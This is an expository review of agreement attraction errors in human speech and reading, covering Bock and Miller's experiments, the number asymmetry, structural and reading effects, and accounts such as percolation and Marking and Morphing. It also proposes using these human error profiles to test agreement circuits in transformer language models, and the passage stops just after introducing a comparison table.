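# Using human agreement errors to test mechanisms found in language models

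## Agreement errors, language models and circuits: the background

In the sentence "The key to the cabinets is rusty", the verb is singular because its subject, "key", is singular. People occasionally say or write "The key to the cabinets are rusty" instead, making the verb agree with the plural noun beside it. Linguists call this error agreement attraction. The noun that should control the verb's number ("key") is the head noun, and the noun that can wrongly influence it ("cabinets") is the attractor.

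Psychologists have studied these errors for decades because the pattern of mistakes gives clues to how people build and understand sentences. The sentences used in those studies later became a standard test for language models, programs that predict the next word of a text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such programs work internally, have since located small groups of components that seem to handle agreement. Those components may also produce the model's mistakes, and data on human errors may help test whether they do.

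### The rule and the four conditions

Which noun counts as the subject depends on the structure of the sentence, not on which noun is closest to the verb. In *Broken Agreement*, Bock and Miller (1991) brought agreement errors into the laboratory and stated the rule that a verb agrees with the highest noun phrase that precedes it in the same clause. In "the key to the cabinets", the phrase "to the cabinets" sits inside the larger phrase built around "key", so "cabinets" is lower in the structure even though it is nearer the verb. Apart from "be", English verbs distinguish singular from plural only in the third person of the present tense ("runs" against "run"), and a past form like "opened" fits any subject. This is why so many experimental sentences use "is" and "are", or "was" and "were".

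Errors can go in either direction. Bock and Miller quote "The time for fun and games are over", where a singular head noun ends up with a plural verb, and a newspaper survey's "Efforts to make English the official language is gaining strength", where the reverse happens. To keep such cases apart, experimenters vary the number of each noun independently. That gives four conditions, labelled with the head noun's number first and the attractor's second:

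| Condition | Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Same number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | The key to the cabinet | is | yes |
| SP | The key to the cabinets | is | no |
| PS | The keys to the cabinet | are | no |
| PP | The keys to the cabinets | are | yes |

SS and PP are the controls. People make some agreement mistakes for reasons unrelated to the attractor: they mishear the sentence, their attention wanders, or they speak a dialect that does not mark agreement. Mistakes of that sort should turn up about equally often whether or not the two nouns match. The attraction effect is therefore a difference, SP compared with SS or PS compared with PP. An error profile lists the error rates for the conditions one by one, without averaging them. (Bock and Miller write "local noun" where this text has "attractor", and computational papers often write "distractor".)

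### Eliciting errors in speech and detecting attraction in reading

A collection of overheard slips doesn't show how many sentences of each type came out right, so Bock and Miller had people finish sentences aloud. A participant heard a recorded beginning such as "The key to the cabinets", spoken fast, then repeated it and added an ending as quickly as possible. The instructions didn't specify what form the ending should take. More than half of the beginnings on each list were fillers, plain noun phrases with no second noun, and each participant heard only one version of each item. Speaking mattered because earlier studies had used printed sentences with a blank for the verb, which kept the head noun in view and let people treat the task as a grammar exercise.

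A response counted as correct, or as an agreement error, only if the participant repeated the beginning accurately and went straight on to a verb that shows number. This rule excludes "The key to the cabinets opened the wrong door", because "opened" doesn't show number, and any response in which the participant said "keys" for "key". When speakers corrected themselves, only the first verb counted. The error rate is errors divided by errors plus correct responses. Subtracting the rate in the matching control condition gives an estimate of attraction itself.

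In a reading experiment, the experimenter supplies the error and measures how much it disrupts reading. The most common method is self-paced reading, in which the reader presses a button to bring up each word and a computer records the time spent on it. An ungrammatical verb normally slows people down. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) explains the logic with "The key to the cabinet were rusty" and "The key to the cabinets were rusty". The two sentences are equally ungrammatical, since "were" needs a plural subject and "key" is singular. If people read "were" faster in the second sentence, the plural "cabinets" has made the wrong verb easier to accept.

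Attraction therefore increases errors in speech but reduces reading time at an ungrammatical verb, so the direction of the effect is easy to get wrong when comparing either measure with a model. Researchers also use acceptability judgments, recordings of the brain's electrical responses, and eye tracking, which *The Reading Signatures of Agreement Attraction* uses. None of these methods gives an error rate in the sense that speech experiments do.

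### From probabilities to surprisal and the agreement gap

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, as defined in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, but most common English words are single tokens. To test agreement, a researcher gives the model "The key to the cabinets" and looks up the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, without needing the model to write anything.

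Two quantities derived from these probabilities recur in the literature. The surprisal of a word is its negative log probability given the preceding words:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Researchers who compare models with readers usually assume, as von der Malsburg and Padó do, that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. This assumption lets them relate surprisal in bits to reading time in milliseconds.

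The agreement gap is the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong form. Equivalently, it is the surprisal of the wrong form minus the surprisal of the correct one. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Context | P(is) | P(are) | Surprisal of "is" | Surprisal of "are" | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet (SS) | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1.64 bits | 6.64 bits | 5 bits |
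| The key to the cabinets (SP) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.32 bits | 4.32 bits | 2 bits |

Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" shrinks the gap by 3 bits, which is an attraction effect. The odds in favour of "is" fall from 32:1 to 4:1, but the gap stays positive, so a researcher who counts an error only when the wrong form is more probable would record no errors.

One advantage of the gap over surprisal is that it isolates the choice between the two verb forms. If the model gives a high probability to a continuation that is not a verb, such as "in" (as in "the key to the cabinets in the hall"), both verb forms lose probability and both surprisals rise, but the gap stays the same if they lose it in the same proportion. Surprisal is the natural measure to compare with reading times. Some papers use natural logarithms, which make the 2 bits above 1.39 nats. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence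 and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, average the gap over many pairs of sentences and base their tests of components on it.

### The parts of a transformer that matter for agreement

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of token positions. For example, "The key to the cabinets" has five positions, with "key" second and "cabinets" last. At each position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers that begins as a representation of the token there. Each layer adds to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this running sum. The model's components do the computing. They take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, which is how earlier components pass information to later ones.

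Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin describe how they work in the 2025 draft of their textbook. At the current position, the head computes a vector called a query. For that position and every earlier one, it also computes a value and a "key" (a technical term, unrelated to the noun "key" in the example below). The head compares the query with each key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The result goes into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head gets information is separable from what information it moves. For example, a head could put nearly all its weight on the noun "key" and still carry something other than grammatical number.

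The other components are the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, which the textbook calls feedforward layers). An MLP works on one position at a time, without access to the others. Its internal units are called neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, which sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern back to the stream. A neuron that responds to plural nouns could mark "keys" as plural at that word's position.

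After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This sum is the same for "is" and "are", so subtracting one log probability from the other cancels it. In natural logarithms, the agreement gap is therefore the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the wrong one, which many circuit papers call the "logit difference".

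The model predicts the verb from the last position, which in "The key to the cabinets" is the attractor, "cabinets". The plural noun is in that position's residual stream from the start, while the singular number of "key" has to get there through attention heads. Information also flows only from left to right, so the model's computation over "The key to the" is identical whether "cabinet" or "cabinets" follows. Any difference between SP and SS must therefore arise at the attractor or, in sentences with more words before the verb, after it.

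Yao and colleagues list three tasks that a minimal agreement circuit has to perform: recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model makes its prediction, and favour the matching verb form. If a model gets SS right and SP wrong, it has performed the first task equally well in both, at least at the head noun's position. The error therefore arises when the model carries the number forward or when it selects the verb form.

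### Circuits, patching, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that researchers propose carries out one behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model is usually represented, as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge means that one node reads what another has written to the residual stream, and a circuit is a subset of the graph. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Yao and colleagues, for example, divide it as finely as individual neurons.

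To show that a component matters, researchers intervene on it. In activation patching they replace a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run "The key to the cabinet" and store the activity of every component.
2. Run "The keys to the cabinet", which differs only in the head noun's number, and store the activity again.
3. Run the first sentence once more, but give one attention head the output it had on the second sentence.

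If the model's preference now shifts from "is" towards "are", that head carries information about the subject's number. A null result is harder to interpret, because the head may be irrelevant or other components may perform the same function and compensate for it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activity with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. An average over singular and plural subjects removes the component's information about number but keeps whatever all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb is due. Replacing the activity with zero removes both. Makou and colleagues warn that a different choice of replacement can lead researchers to a different circuit for the same model and task.

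Researchers then test the circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full model's behaviour remains, a property called faithfulness. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) separates faithfulness from how well the circuit performs the task. The two are nearly the same when the model is usually right. But when the model predicts the wrong verb, a circuit that predicts the correct one performs the task better than the model and is less faithful to it.

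### The errors that an average hides

Faithfulness scores are usually averages over many sentences. Suppose a model picks the right verb in 950 sentences out of 1,000, and all 50 errors fall in the SP condition. A circuit that always picks the right verb agrees with the model 95% of the time but reproduces none of its errors. Its average agreement gap might also be close to the model's. Such a circuit may be a good account of how the model gets agreement right, but it cannot explain why the model sometimes favours "The key to the cabinets are", because at least some of what pushes the model towards the plural is in the part of the network that the researchers ablated. For this reason, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that researchers should score a circuit separately on the inputs the model gets wrong, and check whether it gives the same wrong answers.

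Testing a mechanism against a model's errors requires enough errors to study and some idea of where to find them. A model that is mostly right on ordinary text makes only a few, scattered across many kinds of sentences. Since Bock and Miller, psycholinguists have recorded the conditions in which people tend to make agreement errors, using matched controls for comparison. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) likewise breaks down language models' agreement errors by condition.

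Researchers can use materials like these to run the full model and the circuit on the same four conditions and compare both error profiles with the human one. A faithful circuit has to reproduce the model's own profile, even if that differs from the human one. Researchers can use the human profile to choose which contrasts to test, but it is a prediction about the model only if there is some reason to expect people and models to make errors in the same conditions.

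## Choosing human effects that are secure enough to use

A human result can test a circuit only if it would probably come out the same way with other participants and other sentences. If a difference between two conditions depends on a few unusual sentences, or on how the experimenters set up the task, a circuit's failure to show that difference means little. Psycholinguists often agree about which sentences produce more errors but disagree about why, and their agreement about the sentences is enough for choosing test sentences.

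### The number of the attractor

In Bock and Miller's first experiment, 40 undergraduates each completed 32 experimental sentence beginnings, which gave 1,280 responses. They used the right verb form in 737 and made an agreement error in 63; the scoring rule excluded the rest. Of the 63 errors, 50 came in the SP condition ("the key to the cabinets"), 7 in PS, 4 in PP and 2 in SS.

So errors were rare except when the subject noun was singular and the attractor was plural. This difference between plural and singular attractors is the number asymmetry. It also appears outside the laboratory. In collections of 83 naturally occurring attraction errors, Bock and Miller found that 82% involved a plural attractor. The asymmetry counts against the simplest account of attraction, in which speakers mistake the noun next to the verb for the subject, because that mistake would produce about as many errors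 in PS as in SP.

Bock and Miller also considered whether the errors arose because participants misheard "the label on the bottles" as "the label and the bottles", which takes a plural verb. The same mishearing would also turn "the label on the bottle" into a plural subject, but participants made only two errors in the SS condition.

Their second experiment tested 64 people with new sentences, and they then repeated it with 64 more. Speakers made 29 errors in SP the first time and 25 the second, compared with 1 and 3 in SS. They made 8 errors in PS both times, but 10 and 13 in its control condition, PP. Singular attractors therefore caused no attraction, although speakers sometimes used a singular verb after a plural head noun.

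The direction of the effect was much more consistent across these experiments than its size. SP errors made up about 16% of all SP responses in the first experiment (50 of 320), but only 6% and 5% in the other two (29 and 25 of 512 each). This is partly because speakers in the later experiments more often chose verbs that don't show number, but errors as a share of number-marked verbs, over all conditions, also fell by about half. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) gives average error rates of 13% for SP and 3% for PS over many production studies with simple nouns, taken from Eberhard, Cutting and Bock (2005). These averages are a rough guide to the size of the effect, but a model or circuit doesn't need to match them.

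The control conditions matter more than the averages suggest. Hemforth and Konieczny, in *Proximity in agreement errors*, asked German speakers to write in a missing auxiliary verb after phrases such as "the colour on the canvas", and found these error rates:

| Condition | Errors | Change from the control |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 2.2% | |
| SP | 5.2% | +3.0 points |
| PP | 14.2% | |
| PS | 13.9% | −0.3 points |

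German writers made many errors after plural head nouns whether the attractor was singular or plural, and attractors added errors only when they were plural and followed a singular head. Comparing only SP with PS would therefore wrongly suggest that German reverses the asymmetry. The same mistake is possible with a language model that generally prefers singular or plural verbs.

### Distance between the nouns and the verb

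In 1924 the linguist Otto Jespersen suggested that speakers make agreement errors because they have forgotten the subject's number by the time they reach a distant verb. Bock and Miller tested this by adding two to four words of adjectives before the attractor, so that "the key to the cabinets" became "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". Phrases with a singular subject and a plural attractor, like this one, produced 25 errors in the short version and 25 in the long one.

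The longer beginnings did strain memory, since people made nearly three times as many mistakes repeating them. Participants' scores on a test of memory while speaking were also almost unrelated to how often they got agreement right (a correlation of 0.05). But 50 errors are not many, so the experiment rules out a large effect of this kind of length but not a modest one. If each error is treated as independent, an even split is compatible with the long versions causing anywhere from a little over half to nearly twice as many errors as the short ones.

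It also changed only the head noun's distance from the verb, since the adjectives left the attractor right beside the verb. To test whether this closeness matters, Vigliocco and Nicol (1998) had English speakers turn beginnings like "the helicopter for the flights" into questions. In "Is the helicopter for the flights safe?", the head noun stands between the verb and the attractor. *Subject-verb agreement errors in French and English* (Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol, 2002) reports that errors were as common in questions as in statements, which suggests that attraction in English doesn't require the attractor to be next to the verb.

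The result may not extend to every structure with the verb first. In *Agreement and movement*, Franck, Lassi and colleagues (2006) found no attraction from nouns inside the subject phrase when Italian speakers put the verb before the subject in statements. The English result is also hard to use with a model that processes text from left to right, which must predict "is" or "are" before either noun appears.

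Closeness to the verb clearly does matter in phrases joined by "or". In work that Hemforth and Konieczny describe, Haskell and MacDonald (2002) found that English speakers strongly prefer a verb that matches the nearer noun in sentences such as "The hat or the gloves are red". Hemforth and Konieczny found the same tendency in German:

| Order | Share of singular verbs |
|---|---|
| the hat or the gloves ___ red | 6.7% |
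| the gloves or the hat ___ red | 24.4% |
| ___ the hat or the gloves red? | 45.1% |
| ___ the gloves or the hat red? | 4.7% |

In both statements and questions, people wrote the singular verb more often when "hat" was the nearer noun. But "the hat or the gloves" has no single head noun, so the ordinary agreement rule doesn't determine the right form. The finding shows that people use proximity when grammar leaves the choice open, but not that proximity causes the error in "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Wagers and colleagues cite later work by Haskell and MacDonald (2005), who argue for a small effect of linear distance in sentences with a clear head noun.

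### Structure, or closeness to the head noun

If closeness to the verb matters little, the attractor's place in the sentence's structure may matter more. Bock and Cutting (1992) compared attractors inside a prepositional phrase ("the editor of the history books") with attractors inside a relative clause ("the editor who rejected the books"), matching the two types for length in syllables. Franck and colleagues report that when the nouns differed in number, speakers in this experiment made 37 errors after phrases and 25 after clauses. Solomon and Pearlmutter (2004) found the same difference using their own sentences.

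Franck and colleagues ran a finer test using beginnings with three nouns, such as "the threat to the presidents of the company". Here "of the company" modifies "presidents", and the whole phrase "to the presidents of the company" modifies "threat". The last noun is therefore deeper in the structure than the middle noun, although it is next to the verb. In the English experiment, 40 students heard each beginning and completed it freely. In the French one, 56 students read the beginnings on a screen and had to continue with a form of "être" (to be). The labels below show whether the head, middle and last nouns are singular or plural, in that order. The rates are shares of all responses, including those with misremembered beginnings, so they are lower than rates calculated from number-marked verbs alone.

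| Condition | English beginning | English errors | French errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | the threat to the president of the company | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| SSP | the threat to the president of the companies | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| SPS | the threat to the presidents of the company | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| SPP | the threat to the presidents of the companies | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| PPP | the threats to the presidents of the companies | 3.1% | 1.3% |
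| PPS | the threats to the presidents of the company | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| PSP | the threats to the president of the companies | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| PSS | the threats to the president of the company | 1.3% | 5.8% |

A plural middle noun raised the English error rate from 1.3% to 15.6%. A plural last noun, right beside the verb, raised it only to 3.1%, which was not reliably different from the control. In French, the last noun had no effect. Neither people's ratings of how plausible the phrases were nor their ratings of how easy they were to imagine predicted the errors.

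The number asymmetry is less clear in subjects with three nouns than in subjects with two. In French, a singular middle noun after a plural head (PSP) caused almost as many errors as a plural middle noun after a singular head (9.4% against 9.8%). In English, the error rate for PSP was 10.0%, but it fell to 1.3% when the last noun was also singular (PSS). Bock and Miller also found sizeable attraction from singular nouns in one complex structure. Their third experiment used beginnings such as "the authors that the speech" and examined the verb speakers later produced for "authors". After subtracting the controls, singular inanimate nouns like "speech" produced 18% errors and plural ones 26%. The asymmetry is therefore a safe prediction for nouns in one short prepositional phrase, but much less safe for longer subjects.

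Franck and colleagues took the middle noun's stronger effect as evidence that depth in the structure controls attraction. Gillespie and Pearlmutter (2013), in *Against Structural Constraints in Subject–Verb Agreement Production*, dispute this reading. The middle noun is higher in the structure than the last one, but it is also closer to the head noun in word order and, in the sentences Franck and colleagues used, more closely linked to it in meaning. Any of these differences could explain the result.

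In a 2011 study summarised in the same article, Gillespie and Pearlmutter separated these possibilities. In half of their sentence beginnings, each phrase modified the noun just before it, as in the earlier experiment. In the other half, both phrases modified the head noun, which put the middle and last nouns at the same depth. They also matched the two structures on how closely each noun was linked in meaning to the head noun. Plural middle nouns caused more errors than plural last nouns, and structure made no difference to the size of this effect. If depth were responsible, the effect should have disappeared when the depths were equal. They concluded that the effect depends on closeness to the head noun in word order, together with closeness in meaning, which a second experiment supported.

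In their 2013 article, Gillespie and Pearlmutter re-examined Bock and Cutting's comparison of phrases and clauses. The clause in "the editor who rejected the books" contains a verb rich in meaning, while the phrase has only "of", and the two beginnings describe different situations. For their first experiment, they wrote 24 sets of beginnings in which the phrase used "with" and the clause used "that had". One set, for example, paired a pizza with certain slices and a pizza that had those slices. Another 51 people rated how closely the nouns were linked, and the ratings didn't differ reliably between the versions. In the main experiment, 58 participants read the beginnings aloud and completed them, and another 62 first had to hold them in memory.

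Plural attractors raised the error rate, but no more in phrases than in clauses. A second experiment tested whether richer verbs in the clauses would bring the difference back, and again found no difference. Gillespie and Pearlmutter also describe a French experiment by Franck and Nicol that found the opposite effect, with more attraction from a clause-like modifier ("la grand-mère, en parlant aux filles", the grandmother, while talking to the girls) than from a prepositional phrase. The sentences in that comparison differed considerably in content, so it is weak evidence about clauses in general. Still, these results together make the difference between phrases and clauses a poor choice for testing a circuit, at least with sentences that don't control for meaning.

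The advantage of the middle noun is better supported. Two research groups have found evidence for it, across two languages, and researchers disagree only about why it occurs. A researcher can reasonably test whether a circuit makes more errors in SPS than in SSP. But that result wouldn't show that the circuit represents the sentence as a tree, since word order could produce the same ranking.

Attractors can also be outside the subject phrase. In "the composers that the song", the next verb should agree with "song", but "composers" comes first. When 64 students completed sentence beginnings like this in Bock and Miller's third experiment, they made 37 errors on that verb, 25 of them after a plural animate noun and a singular inanimate subject. Animacy mattered a great deal here, probably because it is hard to think of something a song does to a composer, and speakers sometimes reversed the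 roles. Franck and colleagues (2006) found attraction in a related French construction, where a displaced object comes before both the subject and the verb.

### Attraction in reading

Wagers and colleagues used sentences of this last type to study attraction in comprehension. Their third experiment included "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy". The verb "praise" should agree with "reviewer", and "musicians" is the attractor. They independently varied whether the attractor, the subject and the verb were singular or plural in 48 sets of sentences, and analysed self-paced reading times from 56 people.

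Readers slowed down by an average of 48 milliseconds at the word after an ungrammatical verb. When the subject was singular, a plural attractor reduced this slowdown by 33 milliseconds at that word and by 50 at the next, though only the second reduction was statistically reliable. When the subject was plural, the attractor made no reliable difference at either word. This is the same number asymmetry as in speech, but in reading and with the attractor before the subject. The evidence is weaker than in speech because the direct comparison between singular and plural subjects was significant only at the second word.

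The attractor's number had no reliable effect in grammatical sentences. A plural attractor makes a wrong verb easier to read but doesn't make a correct verb harder. Wagers and colleagues call this pattern the grammatical asymmetry, and most later work treats it as a central fact about attraction in comprehension. Earlier experiments, including one by Pearlmutter, Garnsey and Bock (1999), had found a slowdown in grammatical sentences such as "The key to the cabinets was rusty". Wagers and colleagues suspected that the plural noun itself caused the slowdown. In their first experiment, which had no attractors, readers spent 480 milliseconds on the word after a plural subject and 417 on the word after a singular one, before reaching any verb.

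Their fourth experiment therefore put an adverb between the attractor and the verb, as in "The key to the cells unsurprisingly was rusty from many years of disuse", so that any slowdown from reading a plural could appear before the verb. The 44 readers in the analysis slowed down at the plural noun and at the adverb. At the verb itself, grammatical sentences with plural attractors were still 17 milliseconds slower (341 against 324), which could be attraction or left over from the earlier slowdown. One word later, that difference was 8 milliseconds and no longer reliable, while the effect in ungrammatical sentences was clear. The fifth experiment, with 56 readers in the analysis, left out the adverb. The table gives mean reading times in milliseconds at the word after the verb, including those from the second experiment, which had the same structure as the third but only singular subjects.

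| Experiment | Verb | Singular attractor | Plural attractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: attractor before the subject | wrong | 399 | 341 | −58 |
| | correct | 337 | 331 | −6 |
| 4: prepositional phrase and adverb | wrong | 365 | 333 | −32 |
| | correct | 313 | 321 | +8 |
| 5: prepositional phrase, no adverb | wrong | 416 | 358 | −58 |
| | correct | 314 | 321 | +7 |

The effect at the wrong verb is large and consistent, but the evidence for no effect at the correct verb is weaker than it looks in the table. In the fifth experiment, the slowdown in grammatical sentences grew to 14 and 12 milliseconds over the next two words, with a p-value of about 0.10 each time. Readers also answered a comprehension question after every sentence, and their accuracy does show an effect in grammatical sentences. In the fourth experiment, a plural attractor lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 85.2%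 when the verb was correct, and left it at about 89% when the verb was wrong. Wagers and colleagues analysed reading times only for sentences whose question the reader had answered correctly. If some readers misunderstood the subject's number and then got the question wrong, this exclusion would have removed some of the cases in which a correct verb caused trouble.

### Doubts about the grammaticality asymmetry

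Hammerly, Staub and Dillon (2019) raised a different objection, based on experiments in which people judged whether sentences were acceptable. They argued that the asymmetry largely reflects response bias, in this case a general tendency to answer "acceptable". When they tried to neutralise this bias in three experiments, the asymmetry became smaller.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how bias can create an asymmetry. Suppose a reader's impression of a sentence's acceptability varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is +1 for grammatical sentences and −1 for ungrammatical ones. A plural attractor moves both averages half a unit towards zero, so its real effect is the same size in each. The reader answers "acceptable" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

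| Threshold | Sentence | "Acceptable" with a singular attractor | "Acceptable" with a plural attractor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | grammatical | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 points |
| 0 (no bias) | ungrammatical | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 points |
| −1 (biased towards "acceptable") | grammatical | 97.7% | 93.3% | −4.4 points |
| −1 (biased towards "acceptable") | ungrammatical | 50.0% | 69.1% | +19.1 points |

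If people use a lenient threshold for accepting sentences, they accept nearly all grammatical ones whatever the attractor is, so the attractor's effect hardly shows. Readers who press a button to see the next word don't decide whether to accept the sentence, so extending the argument to reading times requires a further assumption.

Hammerly, Dillon and Wagers (2019) then analysed judgments with a method that separates bias from people's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A mismatching attractor affected both kinds of sentence, but ungrammatical ones more. This suggests that bias exaggerates the asymmetry but does not account for all of it.

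Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg looked for attraction in grammatical sentences by comparing examples such as "The computer installed in the missile is" and "The computer installed in the missiles is". In a 2019 conference poster, *Agreement Attraction (but No Interference) in Grammatical Sentences*, they concluded that attraction occurs in such sentences too. In a 2024 journal article, *Agreement attraction in grammatical sentences and the role of the task*, they considered how this result relates to the participants' task.

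*The Grammatical Asymmetry Revisited* (Parker, 2025) is the broadest defence of the asymmetry. It reviews more than ninety experiments and finds strong support for it. Parker also argues that changing the proportion of ungrammatical filler sentences can artificially produce equal attraction in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the third, fourth and fifth experiments by Wagers and colleagues described above, 13% of all the sentences participants read were ungrammatical.

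Parker's review and the judgment data that account for bias both indicate more attraction in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones. It remains unclear whether attraction in grammatical sentences is zero, or is small and depends on the task. A language model has no experimental task, and its input contains no fillers unless the researcher adds them, so it is also unclear which human experiment would be the right comparison. It is therefore safer to test the weaker claim that a plural attractor helps a wrong verb more than it harms a correct one. A circuit that also slightly harms the correct verb should not count as unlike people for that reason alone.

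### Meaning and word form

Meaning also affects attraction, though not in every way researchers expected. Bock and Miller found that whether an attractor in a prepositional phrase was animate made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the subject suggested several objects: "the label on the bottles", which brings many labels to mind, produced 19 SP errors, and phrases like "the key to the cabinets" produced 18. However, Gillespie and Pearlmutter list this property among those that later work has shown to influence error rates. They also describe experiments by Solomon and Pearlmutter (2004) that found more attraction when the two nouns were closely linked in meaning ("the pizza with the yummy toppings") than when they were not ("the pizza with the tasty beverages").

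The form of a noun can matter too. *Constructing Subject-Verb Agreement in Speech* (1995) found the usual increase in errors with mismatching nouns in Italian, and also examined nouns whose form is ambiguous between singular and plural. In their 2006 review, Franck and colleagues describe the results on meaning and word form as conflicting. For circuit tests, these factors are mainly things to hold constant. If the SP sentences use toppings and the control sentences use beverages, a difference in errors could come from meaning rather than number.

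### How the effects compare

In the table, "secure" means that several experiments with suitable controls agree on the direction of the effect. "Disputed" means that careful experiments or analyses disagree, and "rarely tested" means that few experiments have examined the effect directly. Effect sizes come from particular sets of sentences and can vary severalfold, as they did across Bock and Miller's experiments, so the direction of an effect is a better target for a test than its size.

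| Effect | Direction in people | Typical size | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural attractor after a singular head | more errors in SP than in SS | about 13% errors in SP; 5–16% of all responses in single experiments | spoken completion | secure |
| Number asymmetry, one attractor in a short phrase | more attraction in SP than in PS | about 13% against 3% errors | spoken completion | secure; less regular in longer subjects |
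| Adjectives between head noun and attractor | no detectable change | 25 errors in short and 25 in long versions | spoken completion | rarely tested |
| Questions against statements in English | same error pattern | no clear difference | spoken completion | rarely tested |
| Middle noun against last noun | more errors in SPS than in SSP | 15.6% against 3.1% in English; 9.8% against 0% in French | spoken completion | secure; explanation disputed |
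| Prepositional phrase against relative clause | more errors after phrases in some studies, no difference in others | 37 against 25 errors where found | spoken completion | disputed |
| Plural attractor before a wrong plural verb | faster reading after the verb | 32–58 ms | self-paced reading | secure |
| Number asymmetry in reading | attraction with singular but not plural subjects | 50 ms reduction in the slowdown, against none | self-paced reading | less secure than in speech |
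| More attraction with wrong verbs than with correct ones | larger effect in ungrammatical sentences | 32–58 ms against 6–8 ms | self-paced reading, judgments | fairly secure |
| No attraction at all with correct verbs | no effect in grammatical sentences | not reliably different from zero in reading | self-paced reading, judgments | disputed |
| Close link in meaning between the nouns | more errors when the link is closer | varies with the sentences | spoken completion | supported, but easily confounded with structure |

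## What each explanation of human errors predicts

Psycholinguists have proposed several procedures that would sometimes produce "are" after "The key to the cabinets". In some, the speaker or reader stores the wrong grammatical number for the subject. In others, the stored number is correct, and the mistake comes later, when the speaker or reader looks for the verb's subject and retrieves the wrong noun. A researcher testing a circuit would have to look for the error in a different place in each case.

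### Agreement with the nearest noun

The simplest procedure is to find the last noun before the verb and copy its number. After "The key to the cabinets", this always gives "are". Speakers usually say "is", so the procedure can explain their errors only if they follow it occasionally.

The number asymmetry counts against this account. In subjects with three nouns, a plural middle noun also causes more errors than a plural noun right beside the verb, which the account can't explain even if only plural nouns attract. Agreement with the nearest noun would also give the correct verb in "The musicians who the reviewer praises", where the nearest noun is "reviewer", but "musicians" still causes errors.

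### Feature percolation

Percolation treats a sentence as a tree, with small phrases inside larger ones. Normally a phrase gets its number from its own head noun. Wagers and colleagues describe how this can go wrong:

1. "Cabinets" carries a plural mark. "Key" carries no mark, because singular is the default.
2. The plural mark sometimes moves up from "the cabinets" to "to the cabinets".
3. From there it sometimes moves up again, to the whole phrase "the key to the cabinets".
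4. The verb takes its number from the whole phrase, so the speaker says "are".

Singular nouns have no mark to pass on, which explains the number asymmetry. Adjectives before "cabinets" add no moves, so they should not change the error rate. Deeper plural nouns should cause fewer errors, because the mark can stop at each extra move. Suppose, for illustration, that each move succeeds with probability 0.4. A plural middle noun needs two moves and would cause errors 16% of the time, while a plural last noun needs four and would cause them 2.6% of the time. English speakers' actual error rates were 15.6% and 3.1%. This match is weak evidence, because the probability can be adjusted to fit many results. Gillespie and Pearlmutter's results also favour closeness to the head noun over depth as the explanation.

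Two results from reading are also hard for percolation to explain. First, readers show attraction in "The musicians who the reviewer praise", where the plural mark would have to travel down the tree to reach "reviewer". Second, percolation happens before the reader gets to the verb, so it should make a correct verb look wrong as often as it makes a wrong verb look right. But in a judgment task with 16 people, Wagers and colleagues found that plural attractors raised acceptance of wrong verbs from 25% to 55%, while acceptance of correct verbs hardly changed (93% and 91%). A general bias towards accepting sentences could hide part of an effect on correct verbs.

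### Marking and Morphing

Eberhard, Cutting and Bock (2005), in *Making Syntax of Sense*, replaced the all-or-nothing plural mark with a quantity. "Marking" gives the subject phrase a number based on what the speaker means, and "morphing" combines this with the numbers of the words themselves. For a subject with two nouns, the total is:

S(r) = S(n) + w_H × S(m_H) + w_L × S(m_L)

Here S(n) is the number in the speaker's meaning: 0 for one thing, 1 for several, and something in between for ambiguous cases. S(m_H) and S(m_L) are the plurality of the head noun and the attractor, which is 0 for an ordinary singular noun and about 1.16 for an ordinary plural. The weights w_H and w_L are smaller for nouns farther from the top of the phrase. A logistic function then turns the total into a probability:

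P(plural verb) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(r) + b))

The constant b is a bias towards the singular. Eberhard and colleagues fitted the model to plural verb rates from 17 studies, which gave a weight of 18.31 for the head noun, 1.39 for the attractor, and a bias of −3.42.

In "The key to the cabinets", the speaker means one key, so S(n) is 0. "Key" also contributes 0, and "cabinets" contributes 1.60. Adding the bias gives −1.82, which the logistic function converts to a 14% chance of a plural verb. The same arithmetic for all four conditions can be set beside the human rates that Brehm, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *PIPS*, pooled from experiments on spoken American English:

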